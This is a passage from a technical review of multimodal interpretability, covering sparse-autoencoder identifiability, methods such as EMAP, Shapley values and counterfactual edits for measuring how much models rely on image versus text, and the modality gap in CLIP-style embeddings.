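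Sparse autoencoders rely on this idea, but they also assume that an embedding is a sum of fixed directions. The caption theorem does not support that assumption, since h may bend the space in any smooth way. The two theories also conflict because the caption theorem requires factors to have a density, and a factor that is exactly zero for most inputs has none. They therefore cannot simply be applied in sequence to recover single concepts from paired data.

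In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask when the autoencoder finds the true features. In their model, each feature is independently zero with probability S, and a matrix maps the features into fewer dimensions. Suppose three features with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 share a two-dimensional embedding. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second dimension, so the embedding is (0.5, 0.2). Even an autoencoder with exactly the right directions gives strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which ranks the strongest feature second and misses the third. No method could determine the true strengths from this embedding alone, because features with strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same embedding.

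Recovery becomes exact as S approaches 1, when almost every input with any active feature has only one. This condition is strict. Even if each of 10,000 features appears independently in one input out of 10,000, about 26% of inputs contain two or more.

Cui and colleagues also state that the solution is unique in this limit, but their loss measures only reconstruction, which does not always guarantee uniqueness with the common ReLU activation (which sets negative values to zero). For example, if four features point up, down, left and right in a plane, an autoencoder with four diagonal directions also reconstructs every point perfectly and has zero loss, so the rotation problem remains. An activation that keeps only the largest value rules out the diagonal solution, because one diagonal direction cannot reproduce a point on an axis.

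*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) allows up to K active features per input. It assumes that no combination of up to 2K directions nearly cancels out, which excludes the three-feature example, and that the inputs include sufficiently varied examples of every combination of K features. Under these conditions, any other dictionary of directions that meets the same no-cancellation requirement and describes every embedding exactly needs at least K active features for some input. If it has fewer directions than the original, it needs at least 2K.

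This shows that a unique efficient answer exists, but not that training will find it. Peng and colleagues address training with a second theorem, which shows that an autoencoder too small to hold all the features still approximately recovers the most common ones if its loss is close enough to the best possible and it has the right sparsity setting. In their tests on text embeddings, about 70% of the features in a 4,096-direction autoencoder had matches in every larger one, as the theorem predicts. Features that always occur together remain inseparable. For example, no dictionary could separate trains from tracks if every photograph of a train also showed tracks.

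In a shared image–text space, sparsity can be enough to recover a concept's image and text directions without being enough to show that they represent the same concept. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) considers a concept whose direction differs between image and text embeddings. In the extremely sparse limit, a large enough autoencoder minimizes its reconstruction loss by giving that concept two entries, one per modality. Linking the entries requires another assumption. For example, *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a shared concept has the same average squared activation in both modalities.

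### Where real captions break the assumptions

The most damaging violation is probably that captions omit some details and get others wrong, because this determines what the shared block contains. Cai and colleagues give the example of a large black cat with the caption "A cat that is red". The caption omits the size and changes the colour, so it preserves only the shape. In their model, the best encoders depend only on factors that the captions always include and never distort, and collecting more pairs of the same kind does not change this. An omitted factor may still be predictable if it correlates with one that the captions include.

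They also counted how often captions in LAION-400M, a large web dataset, mention certain concepts. On average, each colour appears in 2.16% of captions and each type of photo post-processing in 0.0118%. These figures suggest that captions provide very uneven supervision, though they don't measure how often captions omit a concept that is in the image, since most images don't contain any given concept.

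Taken literally, the requirement of exact agreement means that one wrong colour word in a million captions would turn colour from content into style, and the theorem would then exclude it from the representation. In practice, however, when Daunhawer and colleagues gave their encoders more dimensions than there were content factors, the encoders also kept the object's colour, which the captions described only loosely. For a real embedding with 768 dimensions, the number of content factors is unknown, so the embedding may well hold a good deal of this partly shared information.

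Captions also break the assumption of smooth, invertible generation. If the hidden factor is the exact shade of a ball, the caption "a red ball" does not determine it, because the caption fits many shades of red. If the factor is the colour word instead, it is discrete, so generation is not smooth. Photographs have a milder version of the invertibility problem, since one object can hide another.

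Trained models don't reach the ideal optimum either. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) prove in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* that at the minimum of the contrastive loss, each image vector coincides with its caption's vector and the pairs spread evenly over a sphere. In the CLIP model they examined, however, image and text vectors occupy different, partly overlapping subspaces. Cai and colleagues also point out that the contrastive loss used in practice need not have the same minimum as the loss in the theorems.

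Some of these violations seem to do little harm. Cai and colleagues trained encoders on real photographs with discrete factors and captions built from templates. Factors were easy to predict from the image representation only if the captions included them, much as the theory for continuous factors would suggest. But these captions always omitted the same factors, whereas people writing captions differ in what they mention. The evidence is weaker for natural captions. Two OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M recognized animals and objects better than emotions and personality traits. Captions rarely mention emotions and traits, but these may also be harder to see in a photograph.

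## Measuring reliance on each modality by changing the inputs

A hospital can test whether a diagnostic model relies on X-rays without knowing what the model's hidden vectors represent. It can withhold a patient's X-ray, or substitute another patient's, and see whether the diagnosis changes. These methods use only the network's inputs and outputs, so they don't require the hidden factors to be identifiable. However, the model has to receive something in place of the original input, and the measured reliance depends on the replacement.

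### Removing or shuffling a modality

The simplest measure is how much accuracy a model loses when the influence of one modality is removed. *Perceptual Score* (2021) normalizes this loss. Researchers can remove the X-rays' influence by shuffling them, so that each report is paired with a random patient's X-ray. A model that ignores X-rays scores zero, and the score can be negative if the X-rays were lowering the model's accuracy.

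Shuffling keeps every X-ray realistic, but if half the patients have an effusion, about half the shuffled X-rays will still show the same finding as the original. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that replacements from the same class and from other classes shift the score in opposite directions, which the average hides. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MSCR*, add that shuffling one modality also disrupts useful interactions with the other, so the drop does not measure what that modality provides by itself.

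Measuring reliance by the change in accuracy can also miss a model's use of the image. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) note in *MM-SHAP* that if a prediction was already wrong, removing the image will usually leave it wrong. Accuracy then stays the same, even if the model relied on the image and misread it. Their other example is a model that judges whether an image and a sentence match. Given an image of a dog and a sentence about a cat, it correctly answers "no match". It will probably give the same answer without the image, so accuracy again stays the same, although the model may have compared the two carefully.

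Removing one modality at a time also misses redundancy between modalities. If the X-ray and the report both reveal the effusion and the model can use either, removing just one doesn't change the diagnosis, so the model appears to rely on neither.

A large drop in accuracy can also come from a model handling a missing input badly, rather than from the loss of important information. *Lluna* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined separately trained single-modality models and then removed inputs. The combination was sometimes less accurate than one of the remaining models alone, even though that model's own input had not changed, so part of the drop came from how the combination handled the missing input.

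### EMAP removes only the interactions

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, wanted to know whether models combine text and images or merely add up separate evidence from each. They call a model multimodally additive if its score has the form f(t, v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v), where t is the text and v the image. Their method, empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP), runs a trained model on every text paired with every image in a test set of N cases and computes

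$$\hat f(t_i,v_i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_i,v_j)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_j,v_i)-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j,v_k)$$

The first term is the average score of text i across all images, and the second is the average score of image i across all texts. Both include the overall average, so the third term subtracts it once. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive function comes closer to the model in squared error over all N² pairs.

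They illustrate the method with a model that answers "yes" when its score is positive. The true pairs are on the diagonal:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

For the first pair, the projection gives −0.40 + 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.8, and for the other two it gives 2.1 and 0.5. The scores have changed but all three answers are the same, so the model's interactions were not necessary for these answers.

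A task that does need them gives a very different result. Hessel and Lee generated pairs of vectors, labelled each pair by whether its dot product was positive, and trained a neural network on them. Neither vector alone gives any information about the label. They also tested LXMERT on VQA2, a visual question-answering dataset whose makers balanced it to resist models that use only one modality. These are the accuracies, with a sentiment task for comparison:

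| Task and model | Original | After EMAP | Constant or random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic dot products, neural network | 99.0% | 53.8% | 50% |
| VQA2, LXMERT | 70.3% | 40.5% | 23.4% |
| Sentiment of tweets, support vector machine | 80.9% | 80.7% | 66.2% |

The sentiment task was one of seven that nobody had balanced, all using social media posts. The best model lost at most 0.2 points on six of them and 2.4 points on the seventh, which was classifying how a tweet's text relates to its image.

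The tweets also show why comparing architectures can mislead. On the sentiment task, a linear model, which cannot represent interactions, reached 76.1%, and the support vector machine, which can, did almost five points better. Removing the interactions leaves nearly all of that gain, so the support vector machine was apparently making better use of the text and the image separately.

However, a model with an additive score can still need both inputs to make a decision. Suppose a model gives 1 point for an effusion on the X-ray and 1 point for an effusion in the report, and raises an alarm above 1.5 points. The score is additive, so EMAP leaves it unchanged, but the alarm needs both inputs. Hessel and Lee count 14 of the 16 logical functions of one text bit and one image bit as additive in this sense, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. With three bits per modality, they sampled more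 than five million random logical circuits and found none that an additive model fits perfectly. They therefore do not conclude that the social media tasks are additive by nature. The models may have had too little data to learn the interactions, or may have been too weak at processing each modality.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

EMAP measures how much interactions between modalities contribute to the model's score, but it does not divide credit among the modalities. Shapley values, which come from game theory, can be used for this. If v(S) is the model's score when the modalities in S are present and a reference input replaces the others, a modality's Shapley value is the average increase in v when that modality is added, taken over every order in which the modalities could be added.

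With an image I and a text T, the Shapley–Taylor decomposition keeps three terms apart:

$$\Phi_I = v(I)-v(\varnothing), \qquad \Phi_T = v(T)-v(\varnothing)$$
$$\Phi_{IT} = v(I,T)-v(I)-v(T)+v(\varnothing)$$

The first two are the effects of adding each modality on its own, and the third is what remains. The ordinary Shapley values split this remainder equally, so the image gets Φ_I + ½Φ_IT and the text gets Φ_T + ½Φ_IT.

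Consider three models that take an X-ray and a report. All three score 0 with neither input and 1 with both. The first detects contradictions between the two inputs, the second adds up their evidence, and the third needs only one of them:

| | Detects contradictions | Adds evidence | Needs either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the X-ray only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Score with the report only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
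| Φ_I and Φ_T, each | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Φ_IT | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ordinary Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss from removing either one | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The ordinary Shapley values are identical for the three models, although losing the X-ray would ruin the first model's performance and make no difference to the third's. For the contradiction detector, they give each modality half the credit for a pure interaction that belongs to neither alone. The three-term version distinguishes the models if the researcher reports the signs.

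Parcalabescu and Frank's MM-SHAP uses ordinary Shapley values, but its players are individual words and image patches. It masks many random combinations of them, estimates a value φ for each, and adds up the absolute values within each modality:

$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{\text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{\text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{\text{image}} |\phi_j|}$$

The score is calculated from changes in the model's output, so it also works when the answer is wrong. On matching pictures and captions, the text share was 35.5% for LXMERT, 50.3% for CLIP and 63.4% for a version of ALBEF. With mismatched captions, LXMERT's share rose to 62.8%, so the figure depends heavily on which cases the researcher includes, even for one model and one task.

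Different measures can also give different results for the same model. On visual question answering, Parcalabescu and Frank report Perceptual Scores for LXMERT of 41.6 for text and 32.5 for images, whereas their own method gives text a share of 51.5%, only slightly more than images. They reject the idea that LXMERT prefers text, citing a text share of 41.9%, but that figure comes from a benchmark on matching captions to images, not from question answering.

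### Interactions in newer models

Published EMAP results for models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The closest substitutes measure the interaction term directly, and in most of them it is small.

*Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) tested language models that take both images and sound as input. Swapping the images and sound clips of two items gives four combinations, which can be used to calculate the interaction, meaning how much the effect of changing the sound depends on the image. For questions about the sound, the base model's interaction was −0.48 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.27). In every configuration, the interaction was smaller in magnitude than the separate effect of either the image or the sound. The negative sign is consistent with a model whose confidence levels off once both inputs support "yes".

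InterSHAP expresses the interaction between modalities as a percentage of the model's total behaviour. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) trained fused models with an objective that rewards synergy. The interaction share rose from 5.78% to 7.32% for detecting humour in videos, and from 1.34% to 2.54% on the medical dataset MIMIC. In both cases, more than 92% of the measured behaviour was still additive.

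*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) also found nearly additive behaviour, in models that predict brain tumour survival from tissue images and RNA data. It measures interactions in the logarithm of the risk. This choice matters because converting log-risks to risks can introduce an interaction. If each modality adds 1 to a log-risk that starts at 0, there is no interaction on the log scale. The corresponding risks are e⁰ = 1 with neither modality, e¹ = 2.72 with either one and e² = 7.39 with both, which gives an interaction of 7.39 − 2.72 − 2.72 + 1 = 2.95. A claim that a model "uses interactions" therefore needs to specify the output scale.

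Unlike EMAP's results, these measure the size of the interaction rather than whether it changes any answers. A small interaction can still change the answer in a close case.

### Edits that change the prediction

A high score for the X-ray doesn't tell a doctor whether the model saw the fluid or the hospital's name in the corner. Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), which Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, introduced, tries to connect the score to something that people can inspect. It works in four steps:

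1. Image and text generators propose small edits to the input, and the search keeps those that change the model's prediction.
2. The edited image and text serve as the reference. CMA runs the model on the four combinations of original and edited inputs and records the log-odds of the original prediction.
3. It averages these over several references and calculates Φ_I, Φ_T and Φ_IT.
4. It compares the three numbers with those of a reference population and flags unusual cases for review.

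Hasić and colleagues tested this by adding shortcuts to two datasets. In a dataset of chest X-rays and reports, they added a hospital marker to 6% of the images to signal the "abnormal" label, and the classifier learned to follow it. In a dataset of handwritten digits with text records, they added a marker to the corner of the image in 2% of the cases and a telltale line to the text in another 2%.

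The detection scores below are AUROCs. Each score is the probability that a random case in which the model followed the shortcut looks more unusual than a random clean case. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| InterSHAP | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.438 | 0.360 |

With the marker present, the average image share for chest X-rays rose from 18.8% to 77.7%. When CMA flagged cases that would rank in the most unusual tenth of the reference population, it detected every image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. The samples were small, with at most 15 cases per group for digits and 10 for X-rays.

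The near tie with InterSHAP suggests that the elaborate edits add little to detecting a shortcut, but they are better at locating it. On the X-rays, the edited region overlapped the marker with a score of 0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.15 for the best competing method. In one example, removing the marker changed the prediction from "abnormal" to "normal", which is much more useful to a reviewer than a percentage. Each search takes 45 to 71 seconds on one graphics processor, so the method suits audits better than live use.

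The main limitation of CMA is that it detects unusual reliance rather than mistaken reliance. It measures how far a case lies from its 25th-nearest neighbour in the reference population, which contained only four examples of each shortcut. If 30% of a hospital's X-rays carried the marker, a reference population of 100 would contain about 30 such cases, and a new one would look normal. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may go undetected. This is a serious gap because a model has more reason to learn common shortcuts.

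### What should replace the missing input

All of these scores depend on the reference that replaces the missing input. MM-SHAP sets missing image patches to zero, which usually means black. On a chest X-ray, air looks dark and fluid looks white, so a black patch over an effusion might look like healthy lung instead of missing information. Sound has the same problem. In *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, Morais and Fuentes (2025) replaced segments with silence, but they consider the choice between silence, white noise and an average of neighbouring segments an open problem.

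Changing the reference can even make a pure interaction disappear. When shuffled inputs serve as the reference, the contradiction detector in the table has no separate effects, only an interaction. Under CMA's rules, the edit must turn "contradiction" into "agreement", so it changes the finding in either the X-ray or the report, but not both. If it changes the X-ray, restoring the original X-ray recovers the full score, while restoring the report has no effect. The formulas then assign 100% of the credit to the X-ray and none to the interaction. If half the references change the X-ray and half change the report, each modality gets 50% of the credit and the interaction is still zero.

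Mismatched pairs are also a concern. For a test set of 500 cases, EMAP evaluates 250,000 pairs, of which only 500 are real. The others might combine a child's X-ray with a report on an elderly smoker. Such pairs do not appear in the training data, so the model's behaviour on them may not reveal much about its behaviour on real cases. CMA's small edits reduce this problem but do not remove it, since the model may still have to score an X-ray without an effusion alongside a report that describes one.

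Hessel and Lee defend mismatched pairs with a good argument from the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Giles Hooker, who favored averaging over all images, not only those that tend to accompany a given text. Suppose a model uses only the X-ray. If researchers average its scores over the X-rays that normally come with reports of effusion, the average will be high, and for other reports it will be low. The report will seem to influence the model even though the model never uses it. Mismatched pairs prevent this error by breaking the correlation between the inputs.

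The disagreement arises partly because people want to know different things. Finding out which inputs the function responds to requires separating inputs that normally occur together, whereas realistic pairs matter more for predicting how the model will behave on future patients. A practical precaution is to try several references. The glioma study replaced missing data with averages, shuffled data and zeros to check that its conclusion did not depend on the choice.

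### Attention weights as a shortcut

There are reasons to doubt that attention weights measure how much each input contributes to a prediction, although many multimodal networks already calculate them and using them requires no extra runs of the model. The weights do not show what later layers do with the resulting averages. Attention to words is also not necessarily attention to text, since a word's vector may already contain information from the image. Parcalabescu and Frank add that attention weights do not show when a word or patch counts against the prediction.

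In *BioSync*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli (2026) describe a network that combines heart, brain, movement and speech measurements from wearable devices. For each modality, they compared the attention weight with the loss of performance when they replaced that modality's data with the training average.

Across seven synthetic scenarios, each average weight stayed between 0.249 and 0.251, while the removal effects ranged from nearly zero to 0.041 in AUROC. The rank correlation between weights and removal effects ranged from −0.32 to +0.32, with a mean of 0.07. Making the weights vary more did not improve the network's performance.

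This result is limited evidence against attention in general. The network has only 1,119 parameters, and when four attention weights are nearly equal, their ranking is mostly noise. The network also has a linear branch that bypasses attention, so a modality with a low attention weight can still have a large effect. A large model with strongly uneven attention might behave differently. Still, the result shows that a network can depend on its modalities to very different degrees without any sign of this in the attention weights.

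Removal effects were also an imperfect guide to the true strength of each modality's signal, which was known because the data were synthetic. The mean rank correlation between the two was 0.37. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues call removal effects the more informative quantity, but not a precise one.

### How added inputs change the credit

Credit also depends on what other inputs the model has. *MERIT* (Alavi and Williamson, 2026) studies a task where this matters a great deal. A listener hears four people talking at once, and a decoder has to determine which one they are attending to from their brain signals, recorded by electroencephalography (EEG), so that a hearing aid could amplify that voice. Glasses could also supply eye and head movements, but these show where the listener is looking, and people don't always look at the person they are listening to.

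Accuracy alone was a poor guide to whether a model used the EEG. An existing model reached 49.9% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance, when its candidate recordings were in the usual format, but shuffling the EEG changed none of its decisions. The model had been identifying the attended talker from the recordings alone, because the dataset's loudness adjustment had clipped the peaks of that talker's speech.

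After removing this clue, Alavi and Williamson shuffled every possible subset of five input streams and calculated exact Shapley values from the changes in accuracy:

| | EEG only | All five streams |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Loss from shuffling everything | 0.397 | 0.544 |
| Credit to the EEG | 0.397 | 0.222 |
| Credit to the view around the gaze point | – | 0.287 |

The decoder improved while the contribution attributed to the EEG fell by almost half. Shuffling all the streams together would not have revealed this drop, because their joint contribution rose.

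The drop in credit does not establish Alavi and Williamson's conclusion that the added streams let the model rely less on brain signals, though they may be right. In the earlier table, a report that is sufficient on its own should get a credit of 1 when it is the only input. If an equally sufficient X-ray is added, the report's credit falls to 0.5, even if the model still reads the report just as well. Comparing the combined decoder's accuracy when only the EEG is intact with the EEG-only model's accuracy would separate reduced use from shared credit.

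In either case, a decoder of this sort would probably fail a driver who listens to a passenger while watching the road. With two-second windows, the EEG alone contributed only 0.026, while the view around the gaze point alone contributed 0.457. Training the decoder to depend more on underused streams did not help, and in one comparison it reduced the credit assigned to the EEG from 0.223 to 0.160.

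### Do models favour text?

The MM-SHAP results show vision-language models relying more on text in some cases and more on images in others, and later studies suggest that the balance depends on the model, the task and the amount of text. Researchers often report, however, that these models neglect images in favour of text. One early reason was that models could often guess the answer from the question alone. For instance, the answer to "how many" questions was often "two".

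Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, calculated Shapley values for six video-language models on 50 to 60 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. They treated the video, the question and the answer options as three modalities, two of them text, so an equal share for video was only a third. Video got less than that in every model except VideoLLaMA3, the newest of the six.

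Summing credit over all frames and words can give a very different result from averaging it. For the older model FrozenBiLM on one dataset, video received 9% of the total credit, but 31% when Pollard and Wray compared the average frame with the average word. For long videos, the total can instead overstate the role of video, because many frames with tiny contributions add up. Adding more answer options also increased the contribution of video, so part of the apparent text dominance comes from tests that are easy to pass by elimination.

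Morais and Fuentes used MM-SHAP on two audio language models and found that the one with the lower audio share answered more music questions correctly. Qwen-Audio answered 44% correctly with an audio share of 0.23, whereas MU-LLaMA answered 30% correctly with a share of 0.50. Qwen-Audio's audio share rose to 0.73 when it had to describe the music instead of choosing an answer. Its responses to single sounds, such as a bell, often matched the right moment in the recording, so it was evidently not ignoring the audio.

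MU-LLaMA's even balance probably doesn't mean that it integrates audio and text well. The method cuts the audio into as many segments as there are text tokens and ignores the signs of their values, so the share would also be close to 0.50 if most of the values were noise of similar size. Consistent with this, Morais and Fuentes found that the model's strong responses were spread throughout the recordings, with negative ones as large as the positive ones.

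The most recent model among these studies is Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, which Hasić and colleagues tested with CMA on 47 dermatology cases, each with a photograph and a written description:

| Length of description | Image | Text | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 41.8% | 29.8% | 28.4% |
| Medium | 24.8% | 36.9% | 38.3% |
| Long | 16.1% | 52.7% | 31.2% |

The photograph had the larger share when the description was short, and the text did when it was long. This shift might be a fault, or it might be reasonable, because a longer description contains more of the evidence and a doctor might also rely on it more. The interaction shares are much higher than those from InterSHAP, but the models, tasks and references all differ. The shares also leave out the sign of the interaction, so they could reflect overlap between the photograph and the text as easily as a true combination of the two.

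Text is not always the dominant input. In *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, swapping the image shifted the models' answers to questions about sound. The evidence that models generally rely more on text is therefore mixed, and most of it comes from outdated models. A hospital that suspects its model relies too little on X-rays would need to test it on data from its own patients, with reports of the usual length.

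## The gap between image and text embeddings

In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Liang, Zhang and colleagues first described the modality gap between image and text vectors. They found it in CLIP, using 5,000 captioned photographs, and in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences. The gap complicates interpretation because distances in the shared space depend on the type of input as well as its meaning.

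### Matching across a gap

Suppose there are photographs of a dog, a boat and a cake, each with a caption, and every embedding has three coordinates and length 1. The first two coordinates represent the subject, with the three subjects evenly spaced around a circle of radius 0.6. The third is 0.8 for photographs and −0.8 for captions. The dog photo is then (0.6, 0, 0.8) and its caption is (0.6, 0, −0.8). These are the cosine similarities:

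| | Dog caption | Boat or cake caption | Boat or cake photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | −0.28 | −0.82 | 0.46 |

The image and text embeddings form separate groups, and the dog photo is much more similar to the boat photo than to its own caption. Every photo and caption still retrieves its match. The contrastive loss is practically zero at CLIP's temperature of 0.01 because each correct match scores 0.54 higher in similarity than the closest incorrect one.

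*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with three pairs of points in a plane. Once each point is clearly closer to its partner than to any other point in the other modality, both the loss and its gradient are close to zero. Perfect overlap would still give the lowest loss, but such a small gradient barely moves the points toward it.

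### Measuring the gap

The usual measure of the gap is the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. It is 1.6 in the example, and Liang and colleagues measured 0.82 for CLIP. But this distance doesn't depend on which images and captions belong together. If photos and captions filled the same region, with each photo's caption placed at random, the distance would be zero and retrieval would fail. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports the average cosine similarity of true pairs.

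Another measure is the accuracy of a linear probe that classifies embeddings as image or text. Chance accuracy is 50%, and a probe on CLIP's embeddings reaches nearly 100%. This accuracy measures how well a flat boundary separates the two groups, but not how far apart they are. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Mager, Nassar and Hansen reduced the distance between the groups' averages from 0.75 to 0.09, but a probe could still separate the groups almost perfectly (*On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, 2026).

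A distance also means little without knowing how spread out each group is. Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, divide by the spread:

$$\text{RelGap}=\frac{\lVert\mu_I-\mu_T\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\mu_I\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert y-\mu_T\rVert^2\right)}}$$

Here μ_I and μ_T are the averages of the image vectors x and the text vectors y. The example has a RelGap of 1.6/0.6, or 2.67.

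In their own experiments, they added small trainable layers, called adapters, to a frozen image–text encoder and made each output a vector of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, which cut the distance between the average image and text embeddings by 97–99%. But such vectors can be very short, which shrinks every distance. On Flickr30k, one such adapter had a distance of 0.022, compared with 0.246 for a similar adapter with ordinary outputs, yet its RelGap was slightly larger (0.324 against 0.277). Their best method did reduce the RelGap, from 0.891 for the original encoder to 0.129, with retrieval slightly below that of a plain linear adapter.

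### Where the gap comes from

Liang and colleagues' first explanation for the gap was initialisation. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. Pairs of images passed through a randomly initialised ResNet, a common image encoder, had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. When they initialised a model 25 times and gave it the same data each time, they got 25 distinct cones. The embeddings from two encoders therefore start apart even if the inputs are identical.

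Chowers and colleagues offer a theory of how this initial gap persists. If the image and text embeddings start as two tight clusters that are far apart, training first flattens each cluster along the line between them. Under some further conditions, attraction and repulsion then cancel along this line, so training aligns the clusters only in the other directions.

The initial separation between image and text embeddings only partly explains the gap. Liang and colleagues rotated the text embeddings before training so that the gap began at 0.04, and training on image–caption pairs widened it to 0.75. With ordinary initialization, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30.

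Mager and colleagues isolated the effect of temperature in their digit experiment. They trained two encoders with the same architecture and initial weights on differently distorted copies of the same images. At a temperature of 0.01, the encoders still ended up 0.75 apart. At 0.09 and above, the distance was about 0.07 or less, and a probe did no better than chance. CLIP's learned temperature starts at 0.07 and ends at 0.01, well within the range where the gap appears. The earlier paper *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) also found a gap after removing the usual suspected causes, and proposed calling it the "contrastive gap".

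The reason has to do with mistakes that the encoders cannot fix. Suppose the right caption has a similarity of 0.30 to a photo and a wrong one has 0.35. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss for this photo is about 5. Even if the encoders cannot reverse the order, they can lower the loss to about 1 by shrinking the difference from 0.05 to 0.005. When a photo is almost equally similar to all captions, and not very similar to any, the captions form a tight cluster some distance away from it.

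Mismatched pairs are one source of such mistakes. Liang and colleagues simulated six image-caption pairs on a sphere, with two pairs mismatched so that each image was closer to the other's caption. At low temperatures, moving the image and text embeddings together raised the loss. This effect disappeared when the mismatch was removed. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) describes a later mathematical analysis that also identifies mismatched pairs and a learnable temperature as key contributors to the gap.

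Incomplete captions are another source of the gap. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) generated images of digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour, and changed how many of these attributes the captions listed. The gap shrank as the captions became more complete. With complete captions, training closed even a large initial gap. They also trained CLIP models on CC12M, a web dataset, and found that the gap grew when they deleted half or three quarters of each caption.

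They explain this by noting that an image encoder cannot predict which details a caption will mention, so it cannot match the caption exactly. It can still lower the loss by moving the image's embedding away from the wrong captions. Since the loss compares images only with texts, this pushes the two modalities apart. In another test, they fine-tuned a model on the shortest captions with its temperature frozen or free to change. The gap grew more when the temperature was frozen, which suggests that a model can use the gap to make its predictions less confident.

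Chowers and colleagues object that if two images share a caption, the loss is lowest when all three embeddings coincide. That example hardly tests the explanation, because it has no other caption for the images to move away from.

Yi and colleagues instead attribute the gap to dimension collapse, in which embeddings use only part of the available space. They prove that if images and texts are confined to two different hyperplanes, the gap converges to the smallest angle between them. Chowers and colleagues found, however, that simulated embeddings could develop a gap without starting out collapsed, and could lose the gap even if they did start out collapsed. The two results are compatible because Yi and colleagues hold the hyperplanes fixed, whereas the simulated embeddings could leave theirs. The theorem does not explain why a trained encoder's embeddings would end up in one hyperplane rather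 than another. Work on sparse autoencoders offers a related explanation, based on directions that only one modality uses.

Most of this evidence is consistent. Distorted digits, mismatched pairs and incomplete captions all prevent perfect matching, and a low temperature increases the penalty for the resulting errors. Initialisation also affects how wide the gap becomes. No single cause seems necessary in every case. Information imbalance can't be, because the gap appeared in the digit experiment even though neither encoder received systematically richer inputs.

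### Effects on different tasks

Comparing models gives little evidence about whether the gap does any harm. Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 models and found that those with a larger gap performed slightly better, but performance was more strongly related to model size and embedding size. After controlling for these, a smaller gap seemed to go with better performance. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that the gap mostly shrinks as encoders grow, but classification accuracy does not follow the same pattern.

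Changing the gap within one model is more informative. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, did this with three CLIP and two SigLIP encoders (SigLIP is a similar model from Google). In each of 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, one direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the averages. They estimated this direction on half the data and tested four changes on the other half:

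| Change to the embeddings | Classification accuracy (points) | Image–text retrieval | Mixed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a fixed offset along the direction | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the direction | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete it and restore length 1 | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract each modality's whole average | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

The retrieval score is the share of queries for which the right item appears in the top 1, 5 or 10 results, averaged over those three cutoffs. Mixed search ranks images and texts in one list and is scored from 0 to 1 by how near the top the right items appear.

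The classifier compares a photo with one caption per class. Subtracting an offset from the photo's embedding changes each class's score by a fixed amount that depends on where the class's caption lies along the offset's direction, so some classes gain and others lose. The subtraction changed 27% of the predictions. Of all predictions, 7.8% went from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right, and the remaining changes were from one wrong answer to another.

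Ordinary retrieval worsens most when the vectors are rescaled to length 1 after the deletion, because this discards information in their lengths about how well they match. A correction based on the geometry of the embeddings raised the retrieval score from 0.707 to 0.844, close to the original 0.851.

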